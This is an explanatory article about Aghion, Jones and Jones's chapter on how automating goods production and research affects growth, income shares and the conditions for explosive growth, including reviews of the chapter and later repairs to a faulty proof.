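# Aghion, Jones and Jones on artificial intelligence and economic growth

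## The chapter and the growth theory it builds on

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones study what happens to economic growth when machines take over more of the tasks that people do, both in making goods and in research. The chapter appeared in 2019 in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*, a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization. The authors treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a continuation of the automation that began with the Industrial Revolution, and use fairly standard growth theory to work out when growth would depart from its long historical path.

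### Origin, authors and reception

The three economists wrote the paper for NBER's first conference on the economics of AI, held in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. They spoke on the second morning, with Patrick Francois of the University of British Columbia as discussant, according to the programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Their conference draft, then three days old, was marked "Preliminary and Incomplete". In its abstract they wrote that growth "is constrained" by what is essential but hard to improve; in the NBER working paper of October 2017 they softened this to "may be constrained". They also moved the automation of research and the possibility of runaway growth from the end to directly after the production of goods. The University of Chicago Press published the book in May 2019, with the chapter on pages 237 to 282.

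Aghion is best known for the model of creative destruction he published with Peter Howitt in 1992, in which growth comes from firms that bring out better products and take the market from makers of older ones. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded them half of that year's economics prize. Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that each generation of innovators may have more to learn than the one before. They respond by studying longer, specializing more narrowly and working in teams, and individual innovators achieve less.

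Much of the chapter's mathematics goes back to Charles Jones. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), he pointed out that many theories tied the long-run growth rate to things that had changed greatly, while American growth rates had shown no large persistent change. He rejected those theories and developed an alternative, semi-endogenous growth, in which ideas become harder to find, so lasting growth needs an ever larger number of researchers and ultimately a growing population. AI might substitute for the additional people that growth requires, a possibility he raised again in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). Since 30 June 2026 he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese translation of one of his later essays.

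In 2023 The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes open reviews of research, asked two economists to evaluate the chapter. Benzell (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, gave it 80 points out of 100, and Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, gave it 92. Trammell thought it the best economics paper so far on its subject, but regretted that it covered so much. Besides the five errors already marked in a corrected copy on one author's website, he found five more, including a faulty step in a proof about explosive growth. None of these five overturned a central conclusion. In their published reply, Aghion, Jones and Jones said of the reviewers' points, "we agree with them all", and attributed the paper's breadth to the conference that had brought the three of them together.

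### The questions and the two themes

Aghion and colleagues wanted to shape a research agenda, and they organized the chapter around several questions. How does automating the production of goods and services affect growth? Is AI compatible with the steady growth rates and steady division of income between workers and owners seen through most of the twentieth century, and should that steadiness be expected to continue? Do the answers change when machines also help produce new ideas? Under what conditions, if any, could growth rates rise massively, or even without limit? Finally, how do competition, the incentive to innovate and the internal organization of companies alter these effects?

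The answers share two themes. One is that AI extends a process that already includes the spinning jenny, the steam engine, electricity and the computer chip. If so, two centuries of data bear on the question, and a model of AI that doesn't fit them is a doubtful guide to the future. The other theme comes from William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of the economy. Growth may then depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

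The chapter's treatment of firms is its loosest. Aghion and colleagues suggest that AI could make it easier to take apart and copy a rival's product. Where imitation is rare, a little more of it may push leading firms to innovate to stay ahead, but if copying is too fast, innovators expect to lose their reward and stop trying. Platforms such as Google's search engine hold data that newcomers lack, and their owners can charge fees that discourage innovation among the businesses that depend on them. Aghion and colleagues also expect flatter hierarchies within firms, more outsourcing of low-skilled work and a larger pay premium for the low-skilled workers who stay. They base this conjecture on British data about firms' research spending, not their use of AI. Seth Benzell, in his review for The Unjournal, called this part "a bit of a disappointment" because it lists phenomena without a model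 to organize them, and he wondered whether AI might just as plausibly strengthen centralization and superstar firms.

Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, considered the politics of a world in which machines do everything better than people. He argued that once machines invent their own successors, redistributing their owners' income would not reduce future growth, however hard the owners resisted. He also expected plenty of human work to remain, because a society's aims change and people would have to keep finding out what the machines were doing, agreeing on what the machines should do instead, and redirecting them.

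### Some terms of growth theory

A production function is a formula that gives an economy's output, Y, from its capital, K (machines, buildings, computers), its labor, L, and its level of technology, A, meaning how much the same machines and workers can produce. Each year people invest part of output in new capital while some of the old capital wears out, and the capital stock grows by the difference. But with a fixed number of workers, each additional machine usually adds less output than the one before, so investment alone cannot keep income per person rising forever. In the standard model, sustained growth in income per person requires a steady rise in A.

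Owners of capital receive part of national income, the capital share, and workers receive the rest. How the two shares change depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one thing can replace another. Suppose one of two goods becomes cheaper. If the elasticity is above one, buyers switch to that good enough to raise its share of their spending. If the elasticity is below one, they buy only a little more of it and its share falls. If the elasticity is exactly one, the case economists call Cobb-Douglas production, the extra quantity offsets the lower price and the shares stay the same.

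In *Growth and Ideas* (2004), Charles Jones started from the fact that ideas are nonrivalrous, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A tractor can plough only one field at a time, but every tractor factory in the world can use the same design. To double its output of tractors, a country needs twice the factories and workers, but it doesn't need a second design. If it also improves the design, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns, and it is why automating research can have much larger effects than automating a factory, including the growth explosions that Aghion, Jones and Jones analyze later in the chapter.

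### Zeira's model and the steadiness of growth

Economists use the word automation broadly, for any technology that lets capital do what labor did before. The White House (2024), in that year's *Economic Report of the President*, gave the example of a windmill that grinds wheat. Joseph Zeira turned this notion into a growth model in 1998, and Aghion and colleagues begin with a simple version of it. Output comes from n tasks:

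Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ

Here Xᵢ is the amount of task i, and the exponents, which add up to one, give each task's importance. One unit of labor produces one unit of a task that nobody has automated; after automation, one unit of capital does so instead. Firms spread their capital over the automated tasks in proportion to the exponents, and spread their workers over the others in the same way. Apart from a constant, the long product then collapses into

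Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where α is the sum of the exponents of all automated tasks. In competitive markets α is also the capital share. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of one, so each task keeps a fixed share of spending however cheap it becomes. When machines take over a task that accounts for 5% of spending, that 5% passes from wages to the owners of capital and stays there.

Automation also raises growth in this model, through investment. Let technology, A, improve by 1% a year, and let people always invest the same fraction of output. The better technology raises output by 1%. A richer economy builds more machines, so that in the long run capital grows as fast as output, and with α at one third this adds another third of a percentage point. The additional output pays for still more machines, which add a ninth, and so on. The series 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … comes to 1.5. In general,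 if A grows at rate g, output per worker grows in the long run at

g / (1 − α)

Raising α from one third to one half therefore lifts long-run growth from 1.5% to 2% a year. Over fifty years, incomes would grow to about 2.7 times their starting level instead of 2.1 times. At an α of 0.9, growth would reach 10% a year. This reasoning assumes a constant investment rate. Benzell objected that if young workers do most of the saving, out of their wages, automation can shrink the income that pays for new machines.

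The larger difficulty is that Zeira's model does not fit the historical record. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out several regularities of modern growth, among them that growth rates and the capital share stay roughly stable over long periods. According to Charles Jones's *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), American output per person grew by 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95% a year from 1950 to 1994. Machines took over an enormous amount of work on farms and in factories during and between those periods. If this automation had raised α from one third to two thirds, growth in Zeira's model would have doubled and workers' share of income would have halved, but nothing close to either change occurred. The stability is only approximate (the American capital share has risen since about 2000). Even so, Zeira's model implies that growth and the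 capital share both rise strongly for as long as automation continues, so it fails much the same test that Charles Jones had applied to other theories in 1995.

Trammell explained in his review for The Unjournal that economists have long been able to match the record of steady growth by assuming that all technical progress makes workers more effective. Taken literally, this means that people work ever faster beside machines that never improve, which he called absurd. Much of real progress consists of more capable machines, but models that included this had trouble reproducing steady growth.

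Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed a solution in 2016. In their model, researchers can either learn how to automate an existing task or invent a new one, which people at first do better than machines. Computers, for example, took over clerks' arithmetic but also created the work of programmers. If researchers invent new tasks as quickly as they automate old ones, the automated fraction of tasks stays constant, and so do the capital share and the growth rate. This fits the past well enough, but it depends on people continuing to have an advantage in the new tasks. Francois noted that new tasks cannot protect labor's share of income once machines do every task better.

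### Baumol's observation

Aghion and colleagues took a different approach that does not need new tasks. They drew on Baumol and dropped the assumption that a task keeps its share of spending when it becomes cheap.

Suppose, for example, that half an hour of work produces either one haircut or one shirt, and a household buys equal numbers of both, so half of its spending goes to the barber. Shirt-making then becomes ten times as productive, while a haircut still takes half an hour. The barber's wage has to keep up with wages in the shirt factory, or nobody would cut hair, so one haircut now costs as much as ten shirts. If the household still buys equal numbers, it spends ten elevenths of its money, about 91%, on haircuts. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease: haircuts become more expensive relative to shirts because productivity rises only in shirt-making.

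The example also shows why growth is limited. A haircut and a shirt together used to take an hour of work and now take 33 minutes, so a tenfold improvement in shirt-making has less than doubled what an hour of work can buy. No further improvement in shirt-making can bring the total below the 30 minutes the haircut takes. This household is an extreme case because it refuses to trade haircuts for shirts at any price, but the spending share moves in the same direction for any elasticity of substitution below one.

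David Autor and Anna Salomons reported some evidence for this pattern in an abstract from NBER's collection for the Toronto conference. Across 19 countries and more than 35 years, employment in an industry fell as that industry's productivity rose, while each country's total employment generally grew with its overall productivity, and many workers moved into services. This supports Baumol's account but doesn't settle the size of the elasticity, because they measured jobs rather than spending. In the chapter, automation causes the differences in productivity growth between sectors, as those where capital has replaced labor improve much faster than those where people still do the work.

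## Automating the production of goods

### A formula for weak links

To bring Baumol's observation into a model of automation, Aghion and colleagues kept Zeira's division between tasks that machines do and tasks that people do, but changed how the tasks combine. They spread the tasks evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and machines cover a length β of it, the automated share. Each automated task gets an equal amount of capital, K/β, and each remaining task an equal amount of labor, L/(1−β). Output is

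Y = A · [β^(1−ρ) · K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which equals 1/(1−ρ). At ρ = 0 the elasticity is one, as in Zeira's model. Aghion and colleagues assume that ρ is below zero, which puts the elasticity below one. The book has "ρ > 0" beside the equation, a misprint that Charles Jones marked on his own copy. With ρ below zero, every task is a weak link, meaning that it is essential and that slow improvement in it limits total output, however much the others improve.

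For example, let ρ = −1, so the elasticity is one half, and let A and L both equal 1. Output is then the harmonic mean of the task quantities, which stays close to the smallest of them. Since there is one unit of labor, the wage in the last column is the part of output that goes to labor.

| Automated share β | Capital K | Amount of each automated task | Amount of each labor task | Output | Capital share | Wage |
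|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3.2 | 20% | 2.56 |
| 1/2 | 16 | 32 | 2 | 3.76 | 6% | 3.54 |
| 3/4 | 4 | 5.33 | 4 | 4.92 | 69% | 1.51 |
| 3/4 | 16 | 21.33 | 4 | 10.24 | 36% | 6.55 |

Quadrupling capital without further automation raises output by less than a fifth. Output cannot exceed 4, however much capital is added, because people still do half of the tasks and their labour is limited. The price of the automated tasks falls so far that the owners of capital receive a smaller share of income. If machines instead take over half of the remaining tasks, output rises by about 54% with the original amount of capital, and its upper limit rises from 4 to 16.

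Two forces therefore pull on the capital share, and Aghion and colleagues describe them as a race. The ratio of the capital share to the labor share is

(β / (1−β))^(1−ρ) · (K / L)^ρ

More automation raises the first term, while more capital per worker lowers the second because ρ is negative. The net effect depends on how quickly machines take over tasks, and Aghion and colleagues did not try to explain that pace. Modeling it as the result of research would have made the answer depend on details that nobody knew enough about, so they chose several paths for β and worked out what followed from each.

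The wage column shows that when machines take over more tasks before the capital stock grows, the wage falls from 2.56 to 1.51 even though output rises. The wage rises to 6.55 once capital has grown to 16. Workers in this example therefore gain from automation only after investment has caught up, which the capital share alone does not show.

Automating more tasks raises output only while each automated task gets more capital than each labor task gets labor, that is, while K/β exceeds L/(1−β). With four units of capital and one of labor, further automation stops raising output once four-fifths of tasks are automated (β = 4/5). Each task then gets five units of capital or labor, and output is 5.

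### Better labor, thinner capital

The same formula can be written as Y = A · F(BK, CL), where B multiplies the effectiveness of capital and C that of labor:

B = β^((1−ρ)/ρ) and C = (1−β)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

When ρ is below zero, the exponents are negative, so a rise in β lowers B and raises C. In the example, moving from β = 1/2 to β = 3/4 raises C from 4 to 16 and lowers B from 4 to about 1.8. Mathematically, this automation has the same effect as making each worker four times as productive and each machine less than half as productive. Aghion and colleagues called the result surprising, since one might have expected the reverse.

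When tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution below one, automation makes capital less effective and labor more effective. Automation lets capital do more kinds of work, which is useful in itself, but it also spreads the same machines over more tasks, so each task gets fewer of them. When substitution is poor, this second effect outweighs the first. Meanwhile, the same workers are concentrated on fewer tasks, so each of those tasks gets more labor. With an elasticity above one, automation would make capital more effective and labor less effective.

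The task model gives a realistic meaning to the old assumption that all technical progress makes workers more effective, which Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 to be roughly what balanced growth requires. In the model, the workers themselves do not have to change. As the share of tasks automated (β) approaches one, the term multiplying capital (B) falls toward one, while the term multiplying labor (C) can keep rising forever. Charles Jones wrote in lecture slides from October 2025 that a constant population concentrates on an exponentially shrinking set of tasks, and "effective" labor grows exponentially.

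### Steady, accelerating and intermittent automation

Aghion and colleagues simulated three paths. In the first, A is constant and automation is the only technical progress. Machines do no tasks in year 0, and each year they take over a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do. The share of tasks done by people therefore shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero, and C grows at the constant rate −θ(1−ρ)/ρ. At ρ = −1 this rate is 2θ, so the 2% growth in C that the simulation assumes requires machines to take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year.

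Economic growth also settles at 2%. The capital share rises from zero and levels off at around one third. Workers keep about two thirds of income, even though they have almost nothing left to do, because their few remaining tasks are scarce and essential. Farming and manufacturing keep shrinking as a share of the economy as their products become cheaper. Newly automated goods offset this decline, so the total automated share of spending stays steady.

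The capital share settles at (s/(g+δ))^ρ, where s is the fraction of output that people invest, g the growth rate and δ the fraction of capital that wears out each year. With ρ = −1, investment of 21%, growth of 2% and wear of 5%, the share is exactly one third. Pascual Restrepo showed the three economists that if θ is too high for investment to keep up with automation, the capital share goes to 100% instead. With these numbers, this would happen if machines took over more than 8% of the remaining tasks a year.

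Charles Jones has pointed out that this result holds only as β, the share of tasks that are automated, approaches one, so it may not describe the United States or any other modern economy. That approach can be very slow. If machines took over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, they would need about 70 years to cover the first half of all tasks and about 230 years to cover nine tenths.

For the second simulation Aghion and colleagues let A grow by 2% a year, and chose the pace of automation so that the capital share stayed constant for 150 years. One might expect a constant share to go with constant growth, but growth accelerates. In this case the growth rate of output equals

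growth of A + β · growth of capital

If capital and output grew at the same rate, output growth would equal the growth of A divided by 1−β, where β is the share of tasks done by machines. That would be about 4% when machines do half the tasks and 8% when they do three quarters. As β rises, a given amount of investment adds more to growth, and the additional output pays for more investment. Zeira's model has the same multiplier, but the capital share has to rise with it. Aghion and colleagues stop all automation in their model after year 150. Labor tasks then limit growth again, the capital share declines, and growth falls back towards 2%.

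This second path requires β to slow down at exactly the right rate, which Aghion, Jones and Jones described as a "knife-edge" condition. Still, it shows that we can infer little about growth from a steady capital share. Before year 150, growth speeds up continuously, but a statistician who looked only at income shares would find nothing unusual.

The third simulation alternates thirty years of automation with thirty years of none, while A grows by 0.4% a year throughout. Growth and the capital share both fluctuate. At year 100 the capital share is fairly high and growth fairly low, which Aghion and colleagues thought "at least superficially similar" to the United States in recent years. They also reported that other parameter values could turn the later fall in the capital share into a rise. In his review for The Unjournal, Trammell found the exercise ad hoc. His criticism seems fair, because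 the simulation explains very little by producing bursts of growth from assumed bursts of automation.

### When the machines improve too

Balanced growth on the first path depends on an assumption that Aghion and colleagues considered too extreme. The assumption is that A stays constant, so a machine that takes over a task never gets better at it. A farm could replace its horses with a tractor, but no later tractor could improve on the first. Real machines improve quickly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated that within tasks the productivity of American capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labor.

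Better machines push the capital share down, just as more machines do, because they make the automated tasks cheaper. The chapter already offered a possible solution, in which machines improve at exactly the rate at which automation spreads capital more thinly, so that the two effects cancel and only the gain to labor remains. Aghion and colleagues acknowledged that this coincidence looked unlikely and left it to others to find a reason for it.

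Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu took this up in 2024. In their model, machines get better while they also spread to new tasks, and growth can be balanced today even though automation is far from complete. In Charles Jones's summary of the model, the capital share equals β/Z, where β is the share of tasks that machines do and Z is the quality of the machines. If β is 0.4 and Z is 1.2, the capital share is one third. If both then double, machines do 80% of the tasks and the capital share is still one third. Jones and Liu also built a version in which innovation itself determines the pace of automation, so they don't have to assume balanced growth.

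It cannot last indefinitely, however, because the automated share can't exceed one, while Z can keep rising. If β creeps up towards one while Z rises from 2.4 to 9.6, the capital share falls to about 10%, and it then keeps falling towards zero. Nearly all income would go to the people who do the last few tasks, which is the opposite of the usual worry about automation. The evidence for the repair is also incomplete. According to Jones and Tonetti, the series that Benjamin Jones and Liu derived for manufacturing shows little improvement in machines since 1960, though the derivation assumes that automation and better machines were the only sources of productivity growth.

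Computers illustrate the force that holds the capital share down. Charles Jones's slides show that income from information technology has remained at a few percent of American GDP since 1985, even though computers have spread to nearly every workplace. In his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

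### Who pays for the machines

All three simulations assume that people invest a fixed fraction of output, regardless of who receives the income. Benzell considered this the chapter's main omission. He argued that neither of the two standard ways of modeling saving supports the assumption. In models he had built with Laurence Kotlikoff and others, automation can reduce young workers' saving so much that later generations end up poorer than they would have been without it. The chapter's models cannot produce that outcome. Aghion and colleagues agreed with all of the reviewers' points, including this one.

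A moderate fall in saving would not end the balanced growth that Aghion, Jones and Jones derived in the weak-link model, but it would raise the capital share above their figure of one third. If investment falls from 21% of output to 14% in the first simulation, with ρ = −1, long-run growth remains 2%, because it comes from C. But output ends up a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been, wages end up about 44% lower, and the capital share rises to one half. If saving comes mainly out of wages, the lower wages could reduce saving further.

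### A rising capital share

Trammell thought that Aghion and colleagues had undersold their model by trying so hard to keep the capital share flat. He wrote that the share has risen over the long run, along with the ratio of capital to output, as the economist Thomas Piketty documented. In a conventional production function, these two trends imply that capital and labor substitute easily for each other, with an elasticity above one. Piketty accepted this conclusion and built his policy proposals on it, although much other evidence points to an elasticity below one.

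Automation could reconcile the two. Between the first and last rows of the table above, capital rises from 1.25 to 1.56 times output, and the capital share rises from 20% to 36%. An economist who ignored automation would infer an elasticity well above one, although the model sets it at one half. On this reading, the gradual rise of the capital share in the first simulation supports the model, and there was no need to try to remove it with the thirty-year bursts.

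Benzell doubted this argument's premise that the capital share has risen. Much of the recorded rise may be higher profits, which firms earn through market power or from scarce assets that happen to complement automation. He thought it more likely that the share of physical capital has been falling, as one would expect with an elasticity below one and plenty of investment. The dispute is hard to settle from income shares alone, because two opposing forces can produce either a rise or a fall. Settling it would require an independent measure of β.

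### Industries and robots

Aghion and colleagues closed by examining the data. They found the recent rise in the American capital share in many industries, including farming, construction, chemicals, computer manufacturing, motor vehicles, telecommunications and retail. The main exceptions were education, health and government, where the share had been flat or slightly rising since 1990, after a large fall between 1950 and 1980 that they could not explain.

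This is roughly what one would expect if automation had advanced further in factories and shops than in schools and hospitals. But Aghion and colleagues warned against drawing any conclusion from it yet, since the growth of dominant firms, higher markups over cost and weaker unions could all have raised the capital share too. The transport equipment industry shows how much factors other than automation matter. Among countries that build cars and aircraft in broadly similar ways, the industry's capital share in 2014 ranged from more than 50% in the United States to around 20% in the United Kingdom. It had risen strongly in recent decades in the United States, France, Germany and Spain, but had fallen since 1995 in Italy and the United Kingdom.

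Using data that Acemoglu and Restrepo had assembled for American industries, Aghion and colleagues compared the change in each industry's use of industrial robots between 2004 and 2014 with the change in its capital share, and found little correlation. Carmakers dominate the data, having installed more than 56% of the new industrial robots bought in 2014. The next largest buyers, makers of computers and electronics, installed less than 12%. Robots were also still a small part of the capital stock in most industries, so even a real effect might have been too small to detect. In a more formal study of data from 1993 to 2007, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels had also found no systematic link between robots and income shares, although industries that adopted robots had faster growth in output per worker.

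Trammell took this combination, higher productivity without a higher capital share, as support for the weak-link model, but the support is weaker than he suggested. In the simplest version of the model, capital alone produces an automated good, so an industry full of robots should have a higher capital share, even as it shrinks relative to the rest of the economy. The robot data fit the model only if production within each industry also depends on weak-link tasks, so that cheaper welding, for instance, raises the share of a carmaker's costs that goes to the people who do everything else. That is plausible for a car factory, but neither the robot chart nor the study by Graetz and Michaels measured how easily one factory task can substitute for another.

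## Automating research, and the conditions for explosive growth

### Machines in the search for ideas

In the models of goods production, technology (A) either stood still or improved at a rate that Aghion and colleagues simply assumed. They next asked what happens when machines help to find the ideas behind it. Computers and laboratory machines already help researchers to obtain data, solve mathematical problems and sequence genomes. Aghion and colleagues therefore divided research into tasks as they had divided production, again with an elasticity of substitution below one. To keep the effect of research separate, they let people make all the goods, so that Y = A·L and income per person grows exactly as fast as A. The idea production function is

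Ȧ = A^φ · F(BK, CS)

Here Ȧ is the amount by which A rises per year, K is the machines used in research, and S is the number of researchers. F is the weak-link formula from goods production, and B and C again depend on the automated share β. The exponent φ measures the returns to past ideas. If φ is positive, existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find, and if it is negative, existing knowledge makes them harder to find. At φ = −2, for instance, the same research effort adds only a quarter as much to A each year once A has doubled. The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and others that implies a long-run growth rate of ideas about one third that of research effort, which corresponds to φ = −2 here.

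Suppose that machines do half of all research tasks, quickly take over half of the rest, and then take over no more. With an elasticity of one half, C quadruples. If machines are plentiful, ideas at first arrive four times as fast, but as A rises, further ideas become harder to find, and growth falls back to its old rate. At φ = −2, income per person ends up permanently about 59% higher than it would otherwise have been. The size of the gain depends on φ, but for any φ below one, income ends up higher without growing faster in the long run.

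If the elasticity were exactly one, a single burst of automation would raise growth permanently, as in Zeira's model. If it were above one, research could proceed without people, and accumulating machines could make growth explode under fairly general conditions, even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues gave this as a reason to concentrate on elasticities below one.

Automation that continues can raise long-run growth even then. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, the researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and C grows at a constant rate g_C. With the number of researchers growing at rate g_S, ideas grow in the long run at

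(g_C + g_S) / (1 − φ)

With φ = −2 and 1% more researchers each year, growth is 0.33% a year without automation. If machines also take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, g_C is 2% (again with an elasticity of one half), and the formula gives growth of 1% a year.

But the formula holds only if machines never become the scarce input. Research capital has to grow faster than C and S together, which here means by more than 3% a year. A φ above zero ensures this, and growth can then continue even with a constant number of researchers. At φ = −2, however, if income per person and population each grow by 1%, output and the capital stock grow by only 2%. Machines become scarce, and growth settles at 0.5%. Trammell and Korinek derive the same rise, from a third to a half of population growth, for the case where machines can do all of the research. Growth would reach 1% only if the machines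 used in research kept getting better or cheaper, as computers have.

### Two kinds of explosion

In the cases discussed so far, automation only raises the growth rate from one constant to another. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two more extreme outcomes. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a mathematical singularity. Writers have used "singularity" for both types. In Aghion and colleagues' reading, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge expected Type II, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted a singularity around 2045, seems to have expected Type I.

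Infinite output is impossible, but Trammell replied in his review that eternal exponential growth presumably is too. He said the categories are still useful because they indicate when growth should accelerate and roughly how dramatically. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) treats a singularity much as physicists do, as a date before which something missing from the model must take over.

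Ord also showed that Type II depends on treating feedback as continuous. In reality, it takes time to design a better machine, build it and put it to work. If each round of improvement takes at least a day, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so output cannot become infinite. An equation that produces a singularity in continuous time may instead produce double-exponential growth, a Type I explosion in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Type II would require the time per round to shrink quickly towards zero. The Type II results below are therefore best read as predictions of very strong acceleration for a while.

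### Automating all of one sector

The chapter gives four examples. In the first, machines do every task in the production of goods, so labor no longer limits output and Y = A·K. If people invest a fraction s of output, a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year and technology improves at rate g, output grows at

g + s·A − δ

Suppose A is 0.5, so that machines worth $100 produce $50 of output a year, and that the saving rate s is 20%, depreciation δ is 5% and A grows at a rate g of 2%. Output then grows by 7% a year. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 17%, and after another 35 years it is 37%, which makes this a Type I explosion. Trammell added that A does not have to grow exponentially for this to happen. Even if a constant number of human researchers improve technology ever more slowly, A still rises without limit, and so does the growth rate of output.

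In the second example, machines do all the research while people still make the goods. The idea production function becomes Ȧ = K·A^φ. Better ideas raise output, people invest part of the output in more machines, and the machines find more ideas. Aghion and colleagues gave the intuition with a simpler equation, in which A takes the place of K:

Ȧ = A^(1+φ)

If φ is above zero, A becomes infinite at time 1/(φ·A₀^φ), where A₀ is its starting level. With φ = 1/2 and A₀ = 1, A is 4 at time 1, 16 at time 1.5 and 400 at time 1.9, and it becomes infinite at time 2. The simplified equation leaves out the constants that fix the unit of time, so 2 could mean two years or two centuries. The full system with capital also has a singularity whenever φ is above zero.

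If φ is zero, the simple equation gives steady exponential growth, and if φ is below zero, growth slows as A rises. On Bloom's estimate, automating research alone would not cause an explosion. Trammell and Korinek note that the answer may differ between fields. In computer chips, efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce, which would correspond to a φ of 0.8 if the industry had not benefited from progress elsewhere. The equation also assumes that doubling the number of machine researchers doubles the rate at which they find ideas, however many there already are. Standard growth models allow for some duplication of effort but still let research expand without limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes that extrapolation.

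Even without an explosion, the temporary effect could be large. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months. The effect might last long enough for machines to learn to do the remaining work in production as well.

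### Explosions without full automation

For the third example, Aghion and colleagues returned to Cobb-Douglas production, with an elasticity of exactly one, and automated part of both sectors. In this example α is the automated share of tasks in goods, β the automated share in research, and σ the strength with which ideas raise output. With constant numbers of workers and researchers, output is proportional to A^σ·K^α and the flow of new ideas to K^β·A^φ. A Type II explosion occurs if

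γ = [σ / (1−α)] · [β / (1−φ)]

is greater than one.

The two factors of γ describe one trip around the feedback loop. Let σ = 1 and φ = −2, and let machines do 80% of the tasks in both sectors. A 1% improvement in ideas eventually leads to 5% more capital, through the same multiplier as in Zeira's model. The extra capital then leads to 1.33% more ideas, and the next trip starts from this larger gain. With 70% automation, one trip turns the initial 1% into only 0.78%, and growth fades. At 75%, the gain stays at exactly 1%, so the threshold for an explosion is 75% of tasks.

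The threshold is higher when ideas are harder to find (a lower φ). If the automated share is the same in both sectors and σ = 1, the threshold is 33% for φ = 1/2, 50% for φ = 0 and 91% for φ = −9. It approaches but never reaches 100% as φ falls further.

Automating goods production can raise γ further than automating research can. At φ = −2, if machines do only a third of the tasks in goods production, complete automation of research brings γ to just one half. For γ to exceed one, machines would also have to do more than two thirds of the tasks in goods production. But if machines do any fixed fraction of research, however small, enough automation of goods production will push γ above one. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, emphasize this asymmetry in their version of the result, which assumes a constant saving rate and no wear on machines. In their model, wages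 in goods production become infinite along with output, so workers gain from the explosion even though their share of income falls. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, have since extended the condition to several research sectors that feed one another.

All of this depends on an elasticity of one, at which enough machines can make up for a shortage of people in the remaining tasks. If machines do three quarters of research tasks, each quadrupling of their number multiplies research output by 2.8. With an elasticity of one half and one unit of human labor, research output could not exceed 16, the same limit as for the output of goods in the earlier example. Aghion and colleagues therefore stated that with an elasticity below one, an explosion requires the automation of all tasks. They considered an elasticity below one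 the natural case, so the 75% should not be taken as a forecast.

That requirement is too strict if automation keeps advancing. Trammell complained that the chapter takes the pace of research automation as given, although better technology presumably makes further automation possible. He noted that growth can explode for some parameter values once a model includes this link. Tadepalli worked out such a case for AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), with an elasticity below one and fixed numbers of researchers and computers. In that model, better AI shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do and gets more work out of each computer on the other tasks.

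Neither a shrinking human share of research tasks nor more efficient computers is enough alone to make progress explode. If the human share shrinks but computers do not become more efficient, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold back the rest. But if both changes happen fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress explodes even though the automated share never reaches 100%. The chapter's stricter requirement applies to incomplete automation.

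### The faulty proof and its repairs

The condition γ > 1 is correct, but Aghion and colleagues' published proof of it is not. To prove the second example, they multiplied the growth rate of ideas by the growth rate of capital. Capital cancels out of the product, leaving a power of A, which let them show that A grows fast enough to become infinite. They tried the same method on the third example, where capital does not cancel. With 80% automation, the product is K^0.6/A², apart from constants. It rises only if capital grows more than 3.3 times as fast as ideas, but they considered only which of the two grows faster. The last step, which turns the product into a positive power of A, therefore doesn't follow.

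Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. Korinek and Suh called the chapter's result a "hypothesis" and took the proof from Trammell and Korinek's survey. Charles Jones (2026) recalled in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* that he was happy the correct proof was not trivial, but suspected there was a cleaner one. He thought the problem was an excellent test for AI models, and on 13 December 2025 he gave it to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which found a short proof. Jones published it three weeks later with the model as the author, and wrote that he wished he had come up with it himself in 2017.

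The proof begins by replacing capital and ideas with

k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ)

In the original equations the growth of each quantity depends on its own level as well as on the other's, which makes them hard to untangle. The new variables remove the dependence on their own levels. Leaving aside the wear on machines, and with c₁ and c₂ as constants,

k̇ = c₁ · a^n and ȧ = c₂ · k^m

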